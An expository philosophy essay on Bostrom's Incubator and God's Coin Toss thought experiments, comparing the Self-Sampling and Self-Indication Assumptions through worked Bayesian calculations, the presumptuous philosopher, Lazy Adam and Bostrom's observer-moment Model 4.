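# God's Coin Toss and the Incubator: Two Rules for Reasoning from One's Own Existence

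## The thought experiment and the answers the two rules give

The Incubator is a thought experiment about what a person may infer from his own existence. Its best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002). A machine called the incubator stands in an otherwise empty world and tosses a fair coin. If the coin falls tails, the machine makes one room with a black-bearded man in it. If it falls heads, the machine makes that room and a second one as well, and the man in the second room has a white beard. The rooms are dark, so no man can see his own beard, but every man knows how the machine works. You find yourself in one of the rooms, and Bostrom asks what your credence should be that the coin fell tails. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. Then the lights come on, you see that your beard is black, and Bostrom asks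 the question again.

The dark stage is the time before you see your beard, and the light stage is the time after. The small outcome is the toss result that leads to fewer people existing, here tails, and the large outcome is the other result. Small and large are clearer labels than heads and tails because some authors use heads for the smaller number, and Bostrom swaps the two words in places when he works out his answers, although his set-up and equations are right.

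The thought experiment first appeared without the incubator, as God's Coin Toss, in Bostrom's doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000). In that version God tosses the coin and makes the men, and the second man's beard is red. Bostrom does not count God as one of the observers, and he suggests in a footnote that an automaton could replace him. He asks only one question, of a man who already knows that his beard is black. The incubator and the division into two stages came a year later, in Bostrom's article *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), where the machine fills either one cell or a hundred. Meanwhile, the physicist Ken Olum had discussed a version with more people, and without beards, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000). In his version God creates either ten people or a thousand, each in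 a numbered room, and you learn that your room is one of the first ten.

As these titles suggest, the thought experiment was meant to bear on larger questions, including the Doomsday argument of Brandon Carter and John Leslie. That argument starts from the fact that you are roughly the 60 billionth human being. This position is a thousand times more probable if 200 billion people will ever live than if 200 trillion will. According to the argument, learning your position should therefore make you think early extinction much more likely. On Bostrom's figures, a 5% credence in the smaller total rises to 98%. The 60 billionth human exists under either total, just as the man with the black beard exists however the coin falls. If you accept the inference in the two rooms, it is hard to see why you should reject it here.

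### The two rules

Under Bayes' theorem, your credence in a hypothesis after seeing evidence is proportional to your credence beforehand multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The dispute over the Incubator is about which numbers to use in the theorem when the evidence concerns who you are.

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) supplies some of those numbers. Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the set from which you treat yourself as drawn. Defining that class is hard in general, but in the Incubator the obvious choice is the men in the rooms, and the arithmetic below assumes it. Bostrom insists that using the word "random" doesn't commit anyone to believing that a lottery assigned souls to bodies. SSA fixes conditional credences. If a third of the observers in your reference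 class have some property, then your credence that you have it, given only that the world is like that, should be a third.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) concerns the step before. In Bostrom's first wording, your existence is a reason, other things equal, to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do. This wording doesn't specify how strongly to favour them. In the usual exact form, which Bostrom states later in the book and Olum writes as an equation, the weighting is proportional, so a hypothesis with twice as many observers gets twice the credence. Bostrom traces the idea to Dennis Dieks, who used something like it against the Doomsday argument in 1992. Bostrom names the assumption mainly to reject it, while Olum defends it. The matter is still open a quarter of a century later. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman,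 2026) lists the standing objections that SIA favours universes with many observers and that SSA's reference class is unsettled. It develops a different rule, which Radford Neal had mentioned briefly in 2006.

The two rules do not always conflict. Bostrom introduces SSA with a case he calls Dungeon, in the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. The world consists of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and everybody knows this. If you are one of the prisoners, SSA says your credence that your cell is blue should be 90%, since that is the fraction of prisoners in blue cells. It makes no difference how the prisoners were placed, as long as this gives nobody a clue about the colour of his own cell. In one argument for this answer, Bostrom imagines the number of blue cells rising to 91, 92 and so on. At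 100 each prisoner can deduce that his cell is blue, and it would be odd if his credence jumped to 1 only at the last step. This argument alone doesn't show that credence must match the fraction of blue cells at every step, and Bostrom relies on betting arguments for the exact figure. But hardly anyone disputes the 90%, and a believer in SIA has no reason to. SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, and here there are a hundred prisoners whether your cell is blue or red.

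The two rules still agree when a coin is tossed, and can differ only if the coin determines how many people exist. In Joe Carlsmith's essay *Learning from the fact that you exist*, God creates ten people whichever way the coin lands. On heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue; on tails, all ten get red. Your jacket is red. SSA makes a red jacket ten times as probable on tails, because everyone has one rather than one person in ten. SIA favors tails by the same factor, because ten times as many people are in your position. Both rules therefore give a credence of 1/11 in heads.

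### Three answers to the Incubator

Bostrom sets out three ways of reasoning, which he calls models. In Model 1, the naive one, your credence in the large outcome is 1/2 both in the dark and in the light, because you know the coin is fair and both outcomes are compatible with everything you see. This reasoning is supported by David Lewis's Principal Principle, by which you should match your credence to a known objective chance. The principle does not apply when you have other information that bears on the result, as you would if you had seen the coin land.

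Model 2 applies SSA without SIA. In the dark your credence in the large outcome is again 1/2. But now consider how probable a black beard was. In the small outcome the only man there is has one, so the probability is 1. In the large outcome one man in two has one, so by SSA it is 1/2. Bayes' theorem then gives, for the light stage,

P(large | black) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3.

Model 3 adds SIA. The large outcome contains twice as many observers, so in the dark it gets twice the credence of the small one, 2/3 against 1/3. The probabilities of a black beard are the same as in Model 2, and the light stage comes out as

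P(large | black) = (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) = 1/2.

There is a quicker way to get SIA's two answers. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, defines SIA as reasoning as if you were randomly selected from all the observers you might be. In the dark, there are three: the lone man of the small outcome, and the black-bearded and white-bearded men of the large one. Each exists on one result of a fair coin toss, so each gets a third of your credence, and the large outcome gets two thirds. Seeing that your beard is black rules out the white-bearded man and leaves the other two equally probable, so each outcome now gets one half.

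Model 1 looks like common sense, and Bostrom argues that it is incoherent. Suppose you are in the dark, about to look in a mirror. You know that a white beard would prove the large outcome, since there is no white-bearded man in the small one. So one of the two things you might see would raise your credence in the large outcome to 1. The other thing you might see must then lower it. To put it in symbols,

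P(large | black) / P(small | black) = P(black | large) × P(large) / P(small).

The factor P(black | small) drops out because it equals 1. The factor P(black | large) is below 1, because in the large outcome you might have been the man with the white beard. Seeing black must therefore lower the odds on the large outcome, but Model 1 leaves them unchanged. Your credence of 1/2 in the large outcome while in the dark must also equal the average of your credence after seeing white, which is 1, and your credence after seeing black, each weighted by the probability of seeing that color. If your credence after seeing black is also 1/2, the average is 1/2 only if the probability of seeing white is zero, but in the dark you know that you might have a white beard.

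The proof is sound, and it rules out Model 1 for anyone who starts at 1/2 in the dark, allows that his beard may be white, and then updates by Bayes' theorem on the conditional credences he already had. Bostrom later gives up Model 2, in the chapter *Observation Selection Theory*, for a fourth answer that depends on how this last step is handled. The proof does not show which of Models 2 and 3 is right. They differ in the credence they assign in the dark, before anyone has seen a beard. In both, seeing a black beard halves the odds on the large outcome, from 1:1 to 1:2 under SSA and from 2:1 to 1:1 under SIA. Model 3 ends at the same figure as Model 1 because it starts higher.

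### The rules as formulas

Carlsmith gives both rules in a form that covers every case of this kind. Take each way the world might be, and call your credence in it before you reason about your own place in it the prior. Let n be the number of people in that world who share all your present evidence, and r the number of people in it who belong to your reference class. Then the weight of the world is

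under SSA, prior × n / r;

under SIA, prior × n.

You divide each weight by the sum of the weights to get credences. If several people in a world share your evidence, you split that world's credence equally among them.

Olum's version is a good test because its numbers are large enough to make the difference substantial. The small outcome has ten people and the large one has a thousand, each with a prior of 0.5. In the dark everyone shares your evidence, so n equals r in both worlds. Under SSA the weights are therefore 0.5 and 0.5, and your credence in the small outcome is 0.5. Then you learn that your room is among the first ten. Ten people share that evidence in either world, so the weights become 0.5 × 10/10 = 0.5 for the small outcome and 0.5 × 10/1,000 = 0.005 for the large one. Your credence in the small outcome rises to 0.5/0.505, or about 0.99.

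Under SIA the weights in the dark are 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, so your credence in the small outcome is about 0.01. (Olum's preprint gives 0.99 for "heads", his small outcome, but his reason, that a thousand possible people would be right and only ten wrong, shows that he means tails.) After you learn about your room the weights are 5 and 5, and the credence is 0.5. The ratios would be the same if you learned your exact room number, say 7, because one person in each world would then share your evidence.

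The same formulas reproduce the answers for Models 2 and 3, for Bostrom's version with one or a hundred people, and for a variant in his thesis. In that variant, the first room holds two black-bearded men however the coin lands, so the total is two or three people. The credences below are for the outcome with more people.

| People in the small / large outcome | SSA, dark | SSA, light | SIA, dark | SIA, light |
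|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 / 3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| 1 / 100 | 1/2 | 1/101 | 100/101 | 1/2 |
| 10 / 1,000 | 1/2 | 1/101 | 100/101 | 1/2 |

The last column is constant because in each of these set-ups, when the light comes on, you see something that the same number of people would see on either outcome. SIA does not always give 1/2, as the red-jacket case showed. The formula also shows that SIA favours worlds with more observers who could be you. The common description, that it favours worlds with more observers of any sort, is inaccurate. Once the light is on, the white-bearded man does not make the large outcome more probable, because you know that you are not him, and adding a million more like him would not make it more probable either.

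Bostrom uses the name SIA for a supplement to SSA, which is why he labels Model 3 "SSA & SIA". Most later writers, as Armstrong notes, use it for the combination. Both usages give the same results, because Bostrom's supplement multiplies the prior by r, the number of people in the reference class, and SSA then multiplies by n/r, so r cancels. Carlsmith thinks that treating SIA as a supplement gives SSA too much credit, since it brings in a reference class only to cancel it, when someone who reasons by SIA could have counted the people in his own position from the start. From here on, SIA means the rule that multiplies the prior by n alone.

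## Whether your own existence is evidence about the coin

In the dark, all you know besides how the machine works is that you exist. Under SSA, this fact has no weight as long as both results of the toss put somebody in a room, so your credence in the large outcome stays at 1/2. SIA treats your existence as evidence. Olum's case for SIA depends on one premise, that you should treat people a coin toss might have produced in the same way as people who exist.

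Suppose God tosses no coin and makes both sets of rooms, one with ten people and one with a thousand. Both sides agree that, in the dark, you should think you are in the larger set, at odds of 100 to 1. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms of your set, you should return to even odds. These are also SIA's answers for the coin toss, and Olum sees no reason why they should change when only one of the sets is real.

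Olum also finds it strange that, if the toss is a quantum event, your credence under SSA depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, both results happen, each in its own branch, and both sets of people exist. On a single-history interpretation, only one set does. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003), accept the dependence and rather like it, because it might let observers tell the interpretations apart. Suppose a theory gives a probability of 10⁻³⁰ to a world with 10⁵⁰ observers and nearly all the rest to a world with 10¹⁰. With a single history, it would be astonishing to find yourself in the crowded world. If both worlds are real, nearly all observers are in the crowded one, even after you weight each world by its probability. Olum's objection is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't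 already find the dependence absurd.

### Olum's two protocols

Olum also describes two experiments whose answers he thinks everyone will accept. You belong to a very large pool of subjects, each in a separate waiting room. In the random protocol, the experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide whether to draw ten or a thousand people at random, and puts them in numbered rooms. She is a hundred times more likely to draw you if she draws a thousand people, so if you find yourself in a numbered room, your credence that she drew a thousand should be about 0.99. It returns to 1/2 when you learn that your room is one of the first ten. In the guaranteed protocol, the experimenter always takes you, and the coin decides whether she adds nine other people or 999. Finding yourself in a numbered room is then no evidence about the coin, so your credence in the larger group stays at 1/2, and it falls to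 about 0.01 when you learn that your room is one of the first ten. The random protocol gives SIA's answers and the guaranteed protocol gives SSA's, so the question is which protocol God's Coin Toss resembles.

Olum argues from symmetry that God's Coin Toss is like the random protocol. In the guaranteed protocol, you know that you would have been put in a room however the coin fell. At most ten people can have this guarantee, because the small outcome has only ten places, so if a thousand people are in rooms, at least 990 of them got there without it. In God's Coin Toss, everybody has the same information. To claim a guarantee, you would have to believe that God was bound to create you however the coin fell, and that in the large outcome most of the other people had no such guarantee. Your existence doesn't show that you had one, since a subject in the random protocol can also find herself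 in a room without having been guaranteed a place.

The natural reply is that creation is unlike the guaranteed protocol, as Olum says, but also unlike the random one, because nobody waits in a pool before God creates him. A subject in the random protocol first expects to stay in her waiting room, so she learns something when she is summoned. You had no such earlier expectation, and if you had not been created, you would not have been there to notice. Nor does a believer in SSA have to claim that he would have existed however the coin fell. He need only say that if the small outcome is the actual one, then he is one of its ten people, which is true of anyone who is able to ask. A thousand people can all reason this way without contradiction, which considerably weakens the symmetry argument.

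His discontinuity argument does not use the pool. In it, the large outcome produces ten billion people and the small one produces N people, a number you know. Under SIA, your credence in the small outcome is N / (N + 10¹⁰). As N decreases from ten billion to 1, this credence falls steadily from 1/2 to about one in ten billion, and it reaches 0 when N is 0. Under SSA, it stays at 1/2 for every N from 1 up, then drops to 0 at N = 0, because you could not exist if the small outcome produced no one.

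The drop is less odd if your evidence is only that somebody exists, since one person is enough to make that certain. Suppose the small outcome produces one person with probability q and otherwise nobody. A believer in SSA who updates on the fact that somebody exists then has a credence of q / (1 + q) in the small outcome, which falls smoothly from 1/2 to 0 as q falls from 1 to 0. Brewer and colleagues get a similar result when they apply their own rule, Full Indexical Conditioning, to life in the universe. With a million habitable sites, a person's existence is evidence that the chance of observers arising at a site is more than about one in a million, but it hardly favors any of the higher values over the others. The discontinuity argument is therefore only as strong as the prior conviction that your evidence is that you in particular exist.

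### Killed, or never created

Armstrong devised a series of cases to close the gap between creation and selection from a pool. God makes a hundred people, one behind a red door and 99 behind blue doors, and nobody can see the colour of his own door. Your credence that yours is blue should be 99%, as in Dungeon. God then tosses a fair coin. On heads he kills the person behind the red door, and on tails he kills the 99 behind the blue doors. You hear that the killing is over, and you are alive. Your chance of surviving was 1/2 whatever the colour of your door, so your survival is no evidence about the colour, and your credence in blue stays at 99%. If you are alive behind a blue door, the coin fell heads, so you should also be 99% confident of heads.

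Armstrong then changes the story one step at a time. First, God tosses the coin before anyone wakes up. Next, the survivors learn the rules only after the killing. Then the victims die before they wake. Finally, God never makes the victims at all. This last case is the dark stage of God's Coin Toss, with 99 people on heads and one on tails. If none of the changes matters, your credence in heads is still 99%, as SIA implies, whereas under SSA it is 1/2.

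Some critics try to stop the series at the first killing, arguing that the survivors are now either one person behind a red door or 99 behind blue ones, with equal probability, so your credence in blue should drop to 1/2. This violates Bayes' theorem, since you started at 99% and have learned nothing that was more probable behind a red door. A better place to stop is the case where the victims die before they wake. In the earlier cases, there are a hundred observers whether the coin lands heads or tails. SSA gives heads a weight of 1/2 × 99/100 and tails 1/2 × 1/100, so it agrees with SIA. Once the victims never wake, the survivors are the only observers who ever existed, and SSA gives 1/2. Stopping here is consistent and follows from SSA itself. But it makes your credence about the coin depend on whether some strangers, now dead, were awake for a moment first, which is hard to believe, though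 not contradictory.

Matthew Adelstein challenges the same point with an example about eggs in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024). Either all of a googolplex of eggs hatch into people, or only a few million do. If the people-to-be had spent a few seconds thinking about this inside their eggs, anyone who hatched would have excellent evidence that all the eggs hatch. Adelstein argues that a few seconds of thought before birth can't make the difference, so hatching is equally good evidence without them, and so is coming into existence. A defender of SSA will answer that the seconds do matter, because they make every egg an observer. An egg also exists on both hypotheses and has a chance of hatching, whereas a person God never makes has no egg, and the example doesn't show that such a person should count in the same way.

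### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a cosmic-scale version of the dark stage. In the year 2100, physicists have two theories left. According to T1 the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and according to T2 it contains a trillion trillion trillion. The theories are otherwise about equally credible, and a simple experiment will decide between them. A philosopher tells the physicists not to bother, because T2 is already about a trillion times more probable. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* (2001) quotes the original wording, in which the philosopher argues from God's Coin Toss. The two theories take the place of heads and tails. As long as you might be any of the observers, SIA multiplies the equal priors by 10²⁴ and 10³⁶, just as it multiplied them by 1 and 2 in the Incubator.

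Olum first replies by accepting the verdict. If everyone agreed on a single theory with many real universes, some of them a trillion times larger than others, he argues, you would be right to think you were in a large one. He thinks the same reasoning applies when the large universe is merely possible. He holds to this even when it cancels a theory's apparent success. John Leslie had pointed to a proposal by the astronomer L. S. Marochnik, on which planets form only around stars at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy. The Sun is near that distance, which looks like strong support. Under SIA, however, the proposal starts out much less probable than a rival with planets everywhere, because it allows so few observers, and the Sun's position only makes the two equally probable again. Olum admits that this is counterintuitive. Ćirković objects that SIA itself is the only reason to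 give the proposal such a low starting probability.

The second reply is that theories with very large universes may deserve lower priors. Olum compares them to a stranger who asks for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow. You refuse, so if you are maximising your expected winnings, you must think the chance that he will pay is below 10%. If he promises ten million dollars and you still refuse, you must think the chance is below one in ten million. Your trust falls at least as fast as the promise grows. If your prior for a universe fell in the same way with its size, this would cancel the boost from SIA, and T1 and T2 would be equally likely again.

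Bostrom and Ćirković call this the OLUM-prior and find no justification for it. Occam's razor is a rule against unnecessary assumptions, and nobody takes it to forbid large amounts of matter. Cosmologists are willing to believe in an enormous or even infinite universe. Besides, the physicists in the story have good theoretical grounds for equal priors.

They also change the story so that the OLUM-prior can't help. Two new theories, T3 and T4, agree on the size of the universe, but on T4 observers are a trillion times more densely packed. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand that an experiment will favour T4, and he loses. Because the experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading, he still gives T3 a credence of only about one in a million, and he bets again. To stop him, the prior would have to penalise the number of observers instead of the size of the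 universe. But such a prior cancels SIA everywhere, which brings back the Doomsday argument that Olum wanted SIA to defeat. This seems decisive against the second reply.

The lost bets themselves prove less. Under SIA, the first loss was a one-in-a-million accident and almost certainly a misleading result, but Bostrom and Ćirković stipulate that it happened. Adelstein adds that nobody should be certain of SIA. If you gave 10% credence to the view that your existence is no evidence here, and averaged the probabilities from the two views, you would start with about 5% credence in T3, and a single good experiment would convince you of it. This makes the philosopher more sensible, but it doesn't make SIA's own figure any easier to accept.

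If only one theory has infinitely many observers who might be you, SIA turns any prior above zero for that theory into a credence of 1. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, a message to a mailing list, concluded that if an infinite universe is possible, SIA makes it certain. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the prior must be above zero and that a probability of one is not quite certainty. Bostrom replied that the conclusion was still a lot to accept. SIA also cannot compare two infinite universes, since both get infinite weight. Adelstein accepts the result and argues that SIA gives you strong reason to think every possible person exists, as they would on David Lewis's view that all possible worlds are real. SSA has the opposite problem, since it gives an infinite reference class a weight of zero if only finitely many people could share your evidence.

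An empirical objection to SIA is that it predicts a crowded universe, but astronomers see no sign of anyone else. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes this as an apparent contradiction, which believers in SIA could resolve only with some mechanism that suppresses observers. But SIA counts only the people who share your evidence, which includes the absence of any visible neighbours. It therefore favours universes with many civilisations that see no neighbours, and these civilisations could be very far apart.

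### Presumption under SSA

Carlsmith's answer to the presumptuous philosopher is that SSA has one too. He makes the coin toss extreme. In the small outcome God creates one person, in a red jacket. In the large outcome he creates one person in a red jacket and a million in blue. These are your credences in the large outcome:

| | In the dark | After seeing a red jacket |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/1,000,002 |
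| SIA | 1,000,001/1,000,002 | 1/2 |

Each rule makes its user almost certain about a fair coin at one of the two stages. SSA can also override scientific evidence. In Adelstein's example, archaeologists find strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us, and a believer in SSA tells them that their data must be wrong, because he would then be unlikely to have been born so late. The example is a little unfair. By the usual estimate, about a hundred billion humans have lived, so a quadrillion more would reduce the odds of the archaeologists' hypothesis by a factor of about ten thousand, and good evidence could overcome that. But the factor of a trillion in the example of the philosopher is also invented.

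The Doomsday argument applies the right-hand column of the table to the human race. Your place in the order of births is like the red jacket, since exactly one person has it whichever total is right. Under SSA, learning your place therefore raised a 5% credence in the smaller total to 98%. SIA first multiplies the odds of the larger total by a thousand, because it has a thousand times as many people you might have been. Learning your place then divides those odds by a thousand, so your credence in the smaller total returns to 5%. Bostrom and Ćirković credit Kopf, Krtous and Page (1994) with the first proof that the cancellation is exact.

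In the presumptuous philosopher's case, SIA has no shift toward the smaller population to cancel, because the philosopher doesn't know his place among all the observers in the universe. Bostrom counts this against SIA. Monton (2002) replies in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* that the Doomsday argument doesn't need that knowledge, and Bradley (2005) defends Bostrom in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*. On Carlsmith's formula, the argument doesn't need an exact rank, because SSA lowers your credence in the larger population whenever the number of people who share your evidence grows more slowly than the reference class. In the philosopher's case the two grow together, so SSA favors neither T1 nor T2.

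Adelstein thinks SSA's kind of presumption is worse than SIA's because it concerns future events. Imagine a device that will destroy the world only if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47, in a world that faces few other threats. If 200 billion people will ever live after a 47 and 200 trillion otherwise, SSA raises your credence in a 47 from 2% to about 95%, while SIA leaves it at 2%. SIA can make you confident that an improbable event happened in the past if it led to more people, but Adelstein compares this to believing that Caesar crossed the Rubicon because of the traces he left, whereas a future event has left no traces. Bostrom's Adam and Eve stories illustrate the same oddity in SSA.

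Adelstein then argues that only SIA avoids this problem. Suppose the first human doesn't know that he is the first, and thinks it equally probable that one person will ever live or ten billion. If he learns that he is the first, Bayes' theorem makes the single-person hypothesis ten billion times more probable than the other. If God then promises him ten billion descendants unless twenty fair coins all land heads, he should expect twenty heads. He can avoid this conclusion only if he favoured the larger population by the same factor of ten billion before learning that he was first, as SIA requires. A weaker preference, such as one proportional to the square root of the population, would cancel only part of the shift.

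The derivation is valid, but not everyone thinks its conclusion is absurd. Brewer and colleagues accept the Doomsday shift. They grant that it will lead people in unusual positions, such as the last human alive, to false conclusions, but answer that any statistical method misleads the few who happen to get unusual data. Adelstein had already rejected a similar defence from Bostrom, on the grounds that it is unreasonable for the first human to expect twenty heads, whether or not that expectation turns out to be wrong.

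The derivation also assumes that the man has a definite credence before he learns his place, and that he updates by Bayes' theorem when he learns it. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that rationality never requires a particular credence about who or where you are when that is all you are uncertain about. The derivation requires such credences. Bostrom's revised answer keeps them but changes the reference class when the man learns that he is the first.

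## Who counts as someone you might have been, and Bostrom's revised answer

Bostrom tests how much SSA's answer depends on the choice of reference class by changing what is in the second room of the Incubator. In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, the first room holds a black-bearded man however the coin falls, and one result also puts something in the second room. You learn that you are in the first room. If the second room would hold another man, your credence under SSA that it is occupied should be 1/3, as in the light stage of the Incubator. If it would hold a rock, your credence should be 1/2, because the only observer is in the first room on either result and finding yourself there is no evidence about the coin.

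Bostrom leaves rocks out of the reference class because a rock can't bet or be mistaken, so the betting arguments for SSA don't apply to it. And no one could be unsure whether he was the man in the first room or the rock in the second. Observers count separately even if they share a body. Bostrom notes that in the variant with two black-bearded men in the first room, the answer is still 2/5 if the two are conjoined twins.

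Often the choice of reference class doesn't matter. Suppose polar bears occupy ten of the ninety blue cells in Dungeon. A prisoner knows he is not a bear, so his credence that his cell is blue should be 80/90, whether or not his reference class includes bears. The choice matters when the size of the class depends on which hypothesis is true.

Olum uses chimpanzees to turn this into an objection. God creates ten humans in the small outcome, and ten humans and 990 chimpanzees in the large one. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If chimpanzees are in your reference class, the weights under SSA are 0.5 × 10/10 and 0.5 × 10/1,000, so your credence in the large outcome is about 0.01. If they aren't, your credence is 1/2. Under SSA, you therefore have to decide whether a chimpanzee is clever enough to count, even though you know you aren't one. SIA gives 1/2 either way, because ten humans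 share your evidence in both outcomes and the size of the class cancels. Bostrom leaves open whether chimpanzees count, along with Neanderthals, angels and people who never happen to think about SSA.

### Lazy Adam

Bostrom gave up Model 2 because of what SSA implies when the class includes every intelligent observer who will ever live, not because the boundary of the class was uncertain. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, he imagines that Adam and Eve are the only people so far. They know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants, and they have a method of conceiving that never fails. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. On ordinary evidence, the probability that such a deer will appear is one in ten thousand.

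If no deer comes, Adam will have been one of the first two people among, say, two billion. Under SSA, being one of the first two is a billion times less probable without the deer than with it. The odds of a deer therefore rise from about 1:10,000 to about 100,000:1, and Adam can be almost certain that one will come. Under SIA, his credence stays at one in ten thousand, because the number of people who share his evidence is the same with or without the deer.

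Adam is in the position of the man who knows that his beard is black. He exists on either hypothesis, and his possible descendants correspond to the man with the white beard. Bostrom denies that SSA gives Adam magical powers. If Adam had really made his resolution, almost certainly no deer would have come, and he would have been wrong through no fault in his reasoning. An outsider who knew the same facts about the world, but did not belong to the reference class, would have put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand all along. For Adam, the resolution is a sign that a deer will come but not a cause of its coming, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but does not cause it. This answers the charge of magic, but under SSA Adam should still expect the deer.

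In a companion case, Eve concludes by similar reasoning that she runs almost no risk of becoming pregnant. John Leslie rejects that conclusion because he thinks SSA works smoothly only where the future is already determined. Bostrom disagrees, and adds that the conclusion would be no more plausible if Eve knew that her world was deterministic. He does not accept these results, but admits that he has no further argument against someone who does. SIA would have avoided them, but he had rejected it because of the presumptuous philosopher case. He needed a rule that gave a probability of 1/2 while the light was off and didn't lower it when the light came on.

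### Model 4

Bostrom gets this answer by dividing people into observer-moments, brief time-segments of an observer. Under the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA), you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. In an example from *Observation Selection Theory*, the only person who ever exists spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another, with amnesia so severe that he can't tell how long he has been anywhere. His credence that he is in the first room should be 2/3 throughout. The length of a moment doesn't matter, as long as all moments are equally long and short enough for the problem.

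In version III of the Incubator, each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light. If we count one observer-moment per man per hour, the small outcome contains two moments and the large outcome four. If all of these moments belong to the same class, the moment of knowing that one's beard is black is one of two in the small outcome and one of four in the large. Bayes' theorem then gives a credence of 1/3 in the large outcome, which is the same answer as Model 2's.

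Model 4 divides moments into three classes: being in the dark without knowing one's beard colour, knowing that it is black, and knowing that it is white. In the dark, credence in the large outcome is 1/2. When a man sees that his beard is black, every moment in his class has the same evidence, whichever way the coin fell. That evidence therefore has probability 1 under both outcomes, and his credence stays at 1/2. A man who sees that his beard is white is certain of the large outcome.

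Bostrom puts the method into a formula, the Observation Equation. You consider every possible observer-moment that has your evidence. Each gets a share, which is the prior probability of its world divided by the number of moments in that world that belong to its reference class. Your credence in a hypothesis is the sum of the shares of those moments for which the hypothesis is true, divided by the sum of all the shares. In symbols,

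P(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P(w_σ) / |Ω_σ ∩ Ω(w_σ)|, summed over all σ in Ω_h ∩ Ω_e.

Here σ is a possible observer-moment, w_σ is its world, Ω_σ is its reference class, and Ω(w_σ) is the set of all moments in its world. Ω_h is the set of moments for which the hypothesis is true, and Ω_e is the set for which the evidence is true. γ is the same sum over all of Ω_e. This is the earlier SSA formula, prior × n / r, with moments in place of people and a reference class that may vary from moment to moment.

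Let h be the large outcome and e the knowledge that your beard is black. One moment in each world has this evidence. With a single class, that moment's share is 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4 in the small outcome and 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 in the large. The sum of these shares, γ, is 3/8, so the credence in the large outcome is 1/8 ÷ 3/8 = 1/3. With Model 4's classes, both shares are 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2, so γ is 1 and the credence is 1/2.

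### Why Model 4 is not Model 1

The naive Model 1 also gives 1/2 in the dark and 1/2 after a man sees a black beard. The two models differ over what a man in the dark should believe on the supposition that his beard is black. In Model 1 the colour is irrelevant, which Bostrom proved incoherent. In Model 4 it is relevant, and the conditional credence in the large outcome is 1/3, as in Model 2. These are the credences in the large outcome under all four models:

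| | In the dark | In the dark, supposing a black beard | In the light, seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Model 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Model 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Model 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Model 4 is consistent at each moment taken separately. But when its user sees that his beard is black, he doesn't adopt the credence that he said, in the dark, would be right for a man with a black beard. In the dark he thinks his beard is black with probability 3/4 and white with probability 1/4. If it is black, his credence in the large outcome will be 1/2 once the light is on, and if it is white, it will be 1. The average is 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 = 5/8. So he expects turning on the light to raise his credence from 1/2 to 5/8 on average.

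This can also lose him money. In the dark, he should be willing to sell for 33 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the outcome is large. The sale is void if his beard turns out to be white. If he then sees that his beard is black, he should be willing to buy the ticket back for 50 cents. He therefore loses 17 cents if his beard is black and breaks even if it is white.

Bostrom argues that the man in the light has lost knowledge as well as gained it. In the dark he knew "this moment is early", which is no longer true. The thought "this observer-moment has a black beard" has changed too, since "this" now refers to a later moment. Bayes' theorem covers adding evidence to what you already have, but not losing some at the same time, so the man in the light need not adopt the conditional credence of 1/3. In the thesis, Bostrom mentions a cruder defence, that the rule has exceptions anyway. For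 example, if a drug gave you crazy conditional credences yesterday, you shouldn't update on them today. He thinks he doesn't need this defence. *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom, 2007) uses the same argument as in the man's case to defend a similar model for a related puzzle, in which a coin toss determines whether a woman wakes once or twice. Philosophers call this kind of answer to the puzzle double halfing.

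The defence is right about what the rule strictly says, but the loss of "this moment is early" can't explain the difference between 1/3 and 1/2. Suppose there is only one man, and a fair coin decides whether he draws a ball from a bag containing one black ball or from a bag containing one black and one white. He holds the ball in the dark until the light comes on and he sees that it is black. He too has lost the knowledge that the moment is early, yet his credence in the mixed bag should clearly be 1/3, the same as his credence in the dark conditional on the ball being black. The Observation Equation gives the same answer, whether his moments form one class or several, because the draw has already divided the mixed bag's prior between the two colours.

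The change of reference class, then, makes the difference in the Incubator. Bostrom's reason for the change is that the moments differ in what they know about how the coin fell, which is the question at issue. But he claims only that this makes separate classes permissible. He prefers them because a single class leads to Lazy Adam and similar results, though he says this reason is not conclusive. The argument proves that Model 2 is optional if one accepts that a reference class may change from moment to moment, but it gives little independent support to Model 4.

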